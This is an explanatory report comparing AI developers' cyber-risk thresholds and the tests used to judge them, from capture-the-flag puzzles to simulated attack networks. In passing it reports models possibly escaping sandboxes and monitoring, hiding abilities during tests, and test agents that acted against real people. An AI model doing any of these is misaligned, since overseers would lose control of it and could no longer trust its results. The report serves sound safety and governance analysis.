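The non-expert threshold depends on how much help counts as "significant". Companies also use "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each developer has to use its own judgement about what these words mean. The Forum concludes that it "may be useful to establish consensus" on the question, the same words it had used in its biosafety brief nine months earlier.

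Jackson and colleagues warn that such words allow a threshold to move as models improve. If a company's staff are used to models that write simple exploits, they may not see a model that writes slightly better ones as a significant change. The company could then keep to the wording of its framework while accepting far more risk than it did when it wrote the framework.

A threshold can be numerical. Jackson and colleagues found that the AI company Magic uses a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, and that OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested more than a doubling of productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later dropped its figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Although one threshold measures cost and the other productivity, they are far enough apart for the difference to matter. A model that made an attack four times as fast, at a quarter of the cost, would have passed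 OpenAI's threshold but fallen well short of Magic's.

The definition would also need to name the task that the number applies to. A tenfold saving on phishing emails helps the hospital gang very little, but the same saving on finding an unknown flaw might make the whole attack possible. The work on bottlenecks could identify the task, so the members already have part of what they need for the definition.

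### Skilled groups are mostly left out

State-backed hacking groups could do the most damage, yet the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally set no thresholds for the help a model gives these groups. It worries less about them because they may gain less from AI tools at first and may pay more attention to international norms. Microsoft is an exception among the Forum's members because its highest level covers help to a well-resourced expert.

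The evidence that skilled groups gain less from AI is limited. Across nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weaker or stronger attackers more. With the best models of late 2025, amateur phishing had the largest increase in risk, while the estimated risk from state espionage fell. That fall came partly from the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder a skilled team, and partly from the narrow ranges they gave for their estimates, which pulled the average down. The result is therefore weak evidence about real state espionage.

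NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, is a stronger reason to include expert groups. A threshold about people with limited expertise would not apply to a model that helped the same attackers build a more destructive version. The automation threshold would apply only if the model could carry out the whole attack alone. Neither threshold would cover partial help to experts, such as a model that finds the flaws while experienced officers plan and run the operation.

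The Forum's members have already written thresholds that cover help to experts. According to the Forum's biosafety brief, several of their biological thresholds cover help to people with doctorates or to moderately resourced state programmes.

### Many small gains or one large one

The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count uplift that is spread across a population of novices or uplift that lets a single attacker do something very large. The four factors that Murray and colleagues use to calculate expected harm make the difference easier to see:

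expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. Five steps with a 40 percent chance each give an overall chance of about 1 percent. If a model raises one of those steps to 80 percent, the overall chance doubles to about 2 percent. If it raises that step only to 48 percent, the overall chance rises to about 1.2 percent.

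All the figures in this table are invented. A model gives 50,000 novices the smaller improvement and one expert group the larger one.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without the model | 50,000 | 10 | 1% | $100,000 | $500 million |
| Novices with the model | 50,000 | 10 | 1.2% | $100,000 | $600 million |
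| Expert group without the model | 1 | 2 | 1% | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Expert group with the model | 1 | 2 | 2% | $5 billion | $200 million |

The model adds $100 million of expected harm a year in both cases, but the non-expert threshold could easily miss both. A developer might well decide that a 20 percent improvement for each novice is not "significant". The expert group's chance of success doubles, but the threshold might not count this because the group's members aren't novices.

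The novices would carry out about 1,000 more successful attacks every year, each costing $100,000, which is far too little to count under SB 53. Police, insurers and security firms would notice the rise and could respond to it. The expert group would achieve nothing in most years, but the chance of at least one $5 billion attack in a given year would rise from about 2 percent to about 4 percent, and there might be no warning before it happened. A developer that cares mainly about catastrophe should worry more about the experts, even though the two groups add the same amount to expected annual losses.

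The example also understates the harm from novices because it keeps their number fixed. Murray and colleagues distinguish "efficacy uplift", a better chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks, and in their scenarios AI contributed to both. If easier attacks drew in another 25,000 novices, expected harm would rise from $600 million to $900 million without anyone becoming more skilled. A developer can test in a laboratory how much its model improves one person's performance, but not how many more people will attempt attacks.

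## Where does each developer draw the line for cyber capabilities?

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum list advanced cyber threats as a key risk in their frameworks, but each has its own description of the point at which a model becomes dangerous. The Forum's table of their cyber thresholds uses the wording from January 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold is one sentence long, while Microsoft's has four levels. Since then, Anthropic has published a main framework with no cyber threshold, and OpenAI has begun to rewrite the document that contains its own.

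### The wording in January 2026

Amazon and Microsoft define their thresholds partly by who the model helps. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of how to attack computer systems. A model reaches the threshold if it gives such a person "material uplift" that would let them discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate "the development and exploitation of such vulnerabilities". Amazon measures this uplift against other publicly available research and tools.

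Microsoft's scale starts at Low, where a model can gather public information about cyber threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack. At Medium, a model can automate parts of simple phishing and similar deception for a low-skilled person. At High, it gives someone of low to medium skill "meaningful uplift" for highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Microsoft's examples are complex malware and new zero-day exploit chains, in which an attacker uses several unknown flaws one after another.

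A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level if it can either meaningfully help a low-skilled person identify and exploit "major vulnerabilities" or enable well-resourced experts to develop and carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. Critical does not clearly require more capability than High, the level below it. A major vulnerability could be an old flaw that the victim never patched, so a model that helped beginners exploit such flaws might reach Critical without being able to find the zero-days that Microsoft mentions at High.

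OpenAI sets its thresholds by what the model can automate, regardless of the attacker's skill. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two examples: a model that automates entire attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and one that automates both finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in a real attack. A model with tools reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

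Some of OpenAI's reasons for these thresholds concern its own systems. A High model that could also work for long periods without direction might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, so OpenAI could lose its ability to track all the other risks. At Critical, OpenAI lists its own infrastructure as a possible target, along with military and industrial systems. None of the other five companies' thresholds mentions an attack on the developer.

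Meta lists three outcomes. Cyber 1 is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows security best practices, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. Cyber 2 is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

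The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the broadest. Anthropic's "Cyber Operations" entry describes a model that can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and gives zero-day exploit chains, complex malware and extensive, hard-to-detect intrusions as examples. Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" describes a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Forum classes this as a capability threshold, but judging expected harm requires much the same estimate as a risk threshold would, and the Forum regards such estimates as unreliable.

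### Anthropic's missing threshold

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, eleven days after the Forum published its report. The policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyber attacks. Its four rows cover chemical and biological weapons of known kinds, new and far more destructive ones, sabotage by AI systems that hold positions of trust, and the automation of research in fields such as AI and weapons development. Anthropic (2026) logged three further versions by 26 May. The listed changes concern the biological threshold, the definition of the AI research threshold and the rules for outside review, and none adds a cyber threshold.

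The January entry was probably not binding either. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could sell a model that had passed a capability threshold only after applying safeguards called ASL-3 and carrying out a follow-up assessment. The changes Anthropic logged when it revised its thresholds in March 2025 concerned weapons of mass destruction and AI research, and the log for 2024 and 2025 describes no cyber threshold that would have required stronger safeguards. Cyber operations therefore seems to be a capability that Anthropic had promised only to monitor. The Forum's table doesn't make this distinction and labels the entry "Capability", like most of the others.

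The four remaining thresholds also work differently from the old ones. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If Anthropic added a cyber threshold, a reader would still have to check whether the safeguards were Anthropic's own plans or recommendations for the industry.

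The omission may follow from Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack as costly as NotPetya would fall well short of that. Anthropic can still discuss cyber attacks in the risk reports it has promised to publish every three to six months, since the four rows are only the minimum those reports must cover.

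In late 2025 Anthropic also announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet California's SB 53. The framework covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers by capability, though the announcement does not give the wording of the tiers. Under SB 53, Anthropic's cyber commitments in the framework have legal force. Its voluntary policy is better known but contains no cyber threshold, so someone who read only that policy would conclude that Anthropic had stopped setting limits in this area.

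### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI also has two documents, but its cyber thresholds are in the voluntary one, the Preparedness Framework. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, which leaves the April 2025 thresholds in place.

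The changes OpenAI has described so far concern when safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from the same day in August, describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Under the 2025 text, a model at High needs safeguards against misalignment (the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) only before large-scale internal use. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. The rewrite could turn these practices into commitments without changing the thresholds.

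When OpenAI announced on 1 September that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold, it described the threshold more loosely than the 2025 text of its framework does. The announcement said that Astra, if suitably equipped, can discover unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and write exploits for them "without a person guiding each step". The 2025 text says "without human intervention", which is stricter, because a model that needed an occasional correction from a person would fit the newer description but arguably not the older one. The newer description also drops the requirement that the exploits be "of all severity levels". The announcement does not amend the framework, but OpenAI's staff decide when a model has reached Critical, so their interpretation of the threshold matters as much as its wording.

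### How the thresholds compare

The Frontier Model Forum's table lists each company's thresholds but not what the company must do on reaching one. The Forum says in general terms that developers apply additional safeguards if a model has reached a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. The last column below gives only that general rule for Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Any of the four may have changed its wording since January; Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May.

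| Company and threshold | Whose ability the model raises | Zero-day discovery | Autonomy | How well defended the target is | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person | Required ("new, high-value vulnerabilities") | The person can automate exploitation | Not stated | Additional safeguards (general rule) |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Not stated | An example | Not required ("enhance or automate") | Not stated | Probably monitoring only |
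| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No cyber threshold in the main policy | – | – | – | Nothing under the main policy; tiers in the compliance framework |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift 1 | Not stated | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not stated | Additional safeguards (general rule) |
| Meta, Cyber 1 and 2 | Not stated | Required for Cyber 2 | Whole attack for Cyber 1; discovery for Cyber 2 | Best practice | Additional safeguards (general rule) |
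| Microsoft, High | Someone of low to medium skill | An example | Not required | Not stated; may be critical infrastructure | Additional safeguards (general rule) |
| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or well-resourced experts | Not mentioned | Not required | Hardened, in the case of experts | Additional safeguards (general rule) |
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Not required; known flaws may count | Whole operations, or discovery and exploitation | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations | Security controls; safeguards before release and large-scale internal use |
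| OpenAI, Critical | Not stated | Required, unless the model runs new kinds of attack alone | Required | Hardened | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Several of the thresholds depend on how well the victim has defended itself, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is little agreement on what counts as best practice. Meta gives patching and multi-factor authentication as examples of best practice. OpenAI refers to "reasonably hardened" targets at High and "hardened" targets at Critical, but its thresholds do not specify how much better defended a "hardened" target must be.

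The emphasis on strong defences also leaves a gap, because most organisations don't have them. A model that could break into a typical hospital and shut it down without help, but failed against a well-run bank, would not reach Meta's Cyber 1. It might reach OpenAI's High, depending on whether a hospital with some machines too old to patch counts as "reasonably hardened". Microsoft's High would cover the model if it gave someone of modest skill meaningful help with a disruptive attack, since Microsoft sets no minimum for the victim's defences at that level. Developers have a good reason to test against hard targets, which show how far a model's ability extends. But if safeguards are required only when a model can defeat a hard target, the threshold leaves out the victims that criminals find easiest to attack.

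Amazon compares its models with publicly available tools, so the risk it accepts could rise as those tools improve. If a competitor had already released a model that found zero-days equally well, Amazon could argue that its own model gave attackers nothing "beyond" what they could already get. OpenAI's High threshold for biology has a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, but its cyber thresholds have none.

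### Meta's threshold for scams

Cyber 3 concerns fraud, which does not require breaking into a computer. Meta describes it as widespread economic damage to people or companies through "scaled long form fraud and scams". "Long form" presumably means schemes in which the fraudster builds trust over weeks before asking for money, such as romance scams and fake investments. These take a lot of labour because someone has to keep up each conversation. A model that could run thousands of convincing conversations at once would remove that limit.

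To detect this ability, a developer would have to measure how well the model persuades people, how long it can keep up a deception and how cheaply someone could run many copies. Tests on zero-days or simulated networks would not detect it. The closest entry in another developer's framework is Microsoft's Medium level, which covers phishing and other deception by a low-skilled person. Microsoft treats this as a sign of limited danger.

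Meta's threshold can count losses that accumulate across many victims, which SB 53's single-incident condition would leave out. The threshold's weakness is that it does not quantify "widespread". Fraud already causes widespread economic damage without AI, so Meta would have to decide how much of the damage its model had added.

### One model tested against six companies' thresholds

Suppose a developer has trained a model that, without human help, reliably finds unknown flaws in popular, fully patched software and writes exploits that work in a laboratory. The model can't run an attack, so a person has to choose the victim, launch the exploit and do everything that follows. With this model, the criminal gang from the earlier example could get into the login servers of all 200 hospitals, but its five members would still have to work their way through each network themselves.

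| Company | Has the model reached a threshold? | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Probably | Whether exploitation is automated if a person launches the exploit |
| Anthropic | In January 2026, yes; under the main policy since February, there is none to reach | How the tiers in the compliance framework would classify it |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | How much expected harm is "severe", and how much the model adds |
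| Meta | Cyber 1 and 3, no; Cyber 2, probably | Whether defenders would find and patch the flaws first |
| Microsoft | High, yes; Critical, probably | How much a beginner could do with the exploit |
| OpenAI | High, almost certainly; Critical, quite possibly | Whether the software counts as many hardened critical systems |

Amazon's threshold includes the automation of "exploitation", which security specialists may use to mean either writing code that takes advantage of a flaw or running that code against a victim, as in Lockheed Martin's kill chain. The model automates the writing but not the attack, so under the second meaning Amazon could conclude that it fell just short of the threshold. That would be hard to defend, since launching a finished exploit may take a few minutes and finding the flaw could take an expert months.

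Under the narrower reading, the model could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold without meeting either of its examples for High. It automates neither whole operations nor exploitation in the sense of an attack, as the High examples require. Critical requires only that a model "identify and develop" working exploits without human intervention, even if nobody launches them. OpenAI would presumably not place a model at Critical while denying that it had reached High. It could still classify the model as High, because its two examples of removing a bottleneck follow the word "including" and so need not be the only ones.

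This also weakens a critic's objection in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The critic worried that the High threshold requires "automating", because models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything. OpenAI could count such help as removing a bottleneck, but it would have to choose to, and a company under pressure to release a model could rely on the examples instead. The critic also thought the Critical threshold "extremely high", and OpenAI announced a model at that level less than seventeen months after publishing the threshold.

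OpenAI could release the model with safeguards if it falls at the lower of the two levels, but might have to halt development if it is at Critical. The level depends on whether the popular software in the example counts as "many hardened real-world critical systems", and on whether the model's exploits cover every level of severity. Under the description OpenAI used for Astra, the invented model would probably be at Critical, because it finds and exploits flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Needing a human to run the attack would not change this.

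Microsoft's levels overlap in a similar way. The gang has some skill, and the model gives it the one thing it could not make itself, so the model reaches High. A complete beginner might use the model to get into a hospital's server and then not know what to do next. But Microsoft's Critical level mentions only the ability to "identify and exploit major vulnerabilities", and the beginner has done both. Assessors who read this literally would have to rate the model Critical because of what it does for the less dangerous attacker.

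Meta requires the discovery of flaws to be automated, but exploitation only has to be reliable, so a human operator would not take the model out of Cyber 2. Giving the model to software makers several months before anyone else might, because they could patch many of the flaws and possibly prevent the outcome Meta fears. That would be a sensible way to release such a model, though the threshold refers to when defenders "find and patch" a flaw and does not mention how long a hospital might take to install the patch.

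Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many groups would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. Two careful teams could easily reach opposite conclusions, so an outsider would struggle to show that Google DeepMind had broken its own rule.

Anthropic's main policy sets no cyber threshold that would oblige it to act, so any obligation would have to come from its compliance framework. Anthropic could still choose to hold a model back, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate.

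If the model in the example found flaws but left people to write the exploits, most of the companies would no longer have a clear duty. On a plain reading, the model would no longer meet Meta's Cyber 2 or OpenAI's Critical threshold, and it might not meet Amazon's threshold or OpenAI's High threshold. State-backed groups would still benefit greatly from a steady supply of unknown flaws, because they employ people who write exploits. Of the current thresholds, Google DeepMind's could cover that benefit if the expected harm were large enough, and Microsoft's Critical level could cover it if the assessors accepted that a supply of new flaws makes possible "novel and effective strategies".

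### Developers outside the Forum

Few developers outside the Forum set a cyber threshold that independent assessors could apply to their models. Magic's threshold, a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs, is one of the clearest because assessors could try to measure it by timing experts with and without the model. xAI has also published a framework. The Forum's 2025 count of published frameworks included neither the French developer Mistral nor any Chinese company.

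Shanghai AI Laboratory would assess the hypothetical model mainly under "uplift", since a person runs the attack. Because the laboratory's framework also considers users and deployment, the same model could fall on different sides of the yellow or red line depending on whether its developer sold it to the public or restricted it to a few security firms.

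## How do developers test whether a model has reached a cyber threshold?

Developers give a model hacking tasks, and experts then judge whether the results mean it has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes five methods: capture-the-flag exercises, benchmarks, cyber ranges, expert red-teaming and controlled trials with people. The first three mostly measure what a model can do alone, so they are mainly useful for testing whether it has reached the automation threshold. Only a controlled trial directly measures how much a model helps people with limited skills, and few published assessments include one.

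Developers often test a model before they add safeguards, after they add them, and shortly before release. The first round matters most for a threshold decision because it shows the most the model could do. Developers use the last round to check whether further training has made the model more capable.

### Hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, the developer puts the model in an isolated environment with ordinary hacking tools and tells it to find a hidden string, the "flag". The model might have to break a weak cipher or exploit a flaw in a small web application. The developer then counts how many exercises the model solved at each level of difficulty.

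The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 short hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 that AISI uses to compare models over time. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at such tasks 73 percent of the time.

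People publish solutions to old puzzles, and a model that saw them in training may score higher because it remembers the answers, a problem called contamination. Amazon used 40 publicly released puzzles for the assessment in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), so contamination could have raised the score. According to OpenAI figures reproduced by the security vendor Penligent, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, but 39 percent on an internal version dated June to August 2026. Contamination may explain the gap, but the newer tasks may also be harder.

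A puzzle also has a guaranteed solution, whereas a gang studying a hospital's login program could waste weeks finding out that it has no usable flaw.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

Testing can also make a model look weaker than it is. Developers use the term "elicitation" for using tools, prompts or extra training to bring out the most a model can do. In its automated tests of Nova Premier, Amazon counted only the tasks the model solved in a single response. An attacker could let the model read the error message and try again, so Amazon's score is closer to a minimum than a maximum.

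Test results also depend on how much work the tester lets the model do. Testers usually limit this in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of AISI's six longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

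Scoring rules differ between companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the scoring rules for about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks use the average success rate of single attempts. For its own CTF puzzles, OpenAI runs 16 attempts and reports whether the model succeeds at least once in 12. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it scores 10 percent under the first rule and about 72 percent under the second.

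OpenAI's rule suits attacks on a private copy of a program, where failures have little consequence and a working exploit is easy to recognise. The single-attempt rate is more informative about attacks on a live network, where one failure might alert the victim. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers' results are hard to compare because there are no standard elicitation methods. It also lists the possibility that a model might conceal its abilities during a test as a problem for future work.

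### Few shared benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that different developers can run in the same way. Knowledge benchmarks contain questions about security, often multiple-choice, while capability benchmarks contain practical tasks, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited, but only two are cited by more than one company. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite SWE-bench Verified. Microsoft cites neither. The Forum says its list is not comprehensive, so the real overlap may be larger.

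The two shared benchmarks soon lost much of their value. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the same month the Forum published its list. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed every Cybench task. Testers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so highly that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

A benchmark can saturate well below 100 percent. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can use each of 898 real flaws to run code of its choice on the target. Its creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow this, so a model that scores 65 percent may have solved every solvable task.

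Saturated benchmarks also made it harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5, because both models scored near the maximum on several tests. Some people added to the confusion by comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined the available benchmarks and placed the version Anthropic gave to its partners about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. It placed GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

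Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw that testers have already described. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, the skill needed to discover zero-days.

Some testers have therefore turned to current software. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a test that gives the model the latest release of an open-source program and asks it to produce the most damaging exploits it can. The testing company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found and exploited several zero-days that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software and mobile systems.

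Contamination is much less of a problem here, because a model is unlikely to have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. But the testers don't know how many flaws exist, so they can't calculate what share the model found. The result also depends on how thoroughly other people have already searched the same software. When the maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited programs, tried Mythos Preview, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

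### Simulated networks

A cyber range comes closest to testing whether a model can carry out an attack alone. Testers build a simulated network, give the model a goal and record how far it gets. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside.

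In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. The newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, though AISI had first reported 2 of 10, the figure in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

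These ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded from the April test only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. That is worrying for organizations such as a hospital that doesn't monitor its systems at weekends, but it doesn't establish that the model had reached Meta's Cyber 1 threshold, which concerns attacks on targets that follow security best practices.

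By July, newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones on average, according to a chart in The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had also spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy has stronger protections, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model must obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the part of the network that holds research data.

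On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had succeeded in every completed run of the Zero Energy cyber range. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

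Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. It also lists several features that made the test easier than a real attack. The range's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one of Windows' defences for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach protected services without first taking over the machines meant to block their way.

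AISI ran the test without internet access, which may have made it harder, since an attacker's model could look things up or download tools. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents used internet access to act against real people, and that it has since tightened its controls.

The result is still directly relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold, which partly concerns models that devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. The Astra models received only an objective and developed their own techniques, but the objective was narrow. The models also started further inside the network than AISI intended, so the test provides little evidence about the first stages of an attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's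 cyber defence agency, said the results should not be taken as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### What ten runs can show

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed. A confidence interval shows how rough. If a model finishes k of n runs, let p = k/n and z = 1.96. The Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives this 95 percent interval:

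[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 10 runs this is (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11 to 60 percent.

| Range | Model | Runs finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
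| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The rise from three successes to six is therefore weak evidence by itself that the newer version was better, though it probably was, since it also finished Cooling Tower.

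Small samples are more useful for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold than for ranking models. Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do, and a single genuine success shows that it can do the task under those conditions. Failures are much less informative, because a model with a 10 percent chance of success would fail ten runs in a row about 35 percent of the time. An attacker could keep trying. AISI puts the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, 20 attempts would cost $1,700, and a model with a 10 percent chance per attempt would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once if nobody interrupted it.

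To rule out a success rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs 59 attempts on a network, all of them failures. The result applies only to that network. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes leave little doubt that it can succeed on Zero Energy, but they don't show how often it would succeed on other networks.

Government testers do publish this kind of uncertainty. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results with 95 percent intervals.

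### Testing the bottlenecks

Google DeepMind has tried to connect its tests more closely to real attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes seven typical attack chains, including phishing and malware. These are based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and on records of past break-ins.

The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, using the incident records and a survey in which experts estimated the relative resources each stage requires. They wanted a test for each bottleneck that would show how much a model reduced the resources an attacker needs. A test might measure, for example, how long the task took with and without the model, or how easily the model could repeat the task against many targets.

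For its tests, the team used 50 puzzles from an outside company, Pattern Labs. The puzzles were unpublished, which reduced the risk that the model had seen them in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both of the simplest, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The team concluded that, at the time, AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale and did not give them breakthrough abilities.

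That conclusion describes the models of early 2025 and is now out of date, but the method is still useful because it directs testing to the stages where help would matter. It also showed that testers were paying a lot of attention to exploiting flaws and much less to reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping a foothold in a network, where the team thought models had significant potential.

Past misuse is an imperfect guide, however, because attackers mostly ask for help that existing models can give. The 12,000 old cases may therefore contain few examples of an ability that a new model has just acquired. Puzzle scores also don't measure how much time or skill a model would save the hospital gang. To measure that, researchers have to watch people attempt the same task with and without the model.

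### Tests with people

In expert red-teaming, security specialists ask the model for exploits, unknown flaws or deceptive messages and pursue whatever looks promising. Amazon combined this with automated tests in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Red teams examined the model in realistic environments. On Cybench, Nova 2.0 Lite improved by 7.5 percent over the older Nova 1.0 Pro, mostly on tasks rated easy or very easy.

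Specialists may notice abilities that a fixed test would miss, but their findings depend on how skilled they are and how much time they have. They also know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is wrong, so an expert getting a working exploit from the model doesn't show that the "moderately skilled actor" in Amazon's threshold could do the same.

A controlled trial can measure uplift, which is how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly give some people the model and others only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do the same tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's appendix of published cyber evaluations labels only two of its 44 entries as uplift studies. One is the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, and the other is CyberSecEval 3, a set of tests that Meta also published. Both date from 2024, before any model could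 complete one of AISI's expert-level tasks, so their results are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

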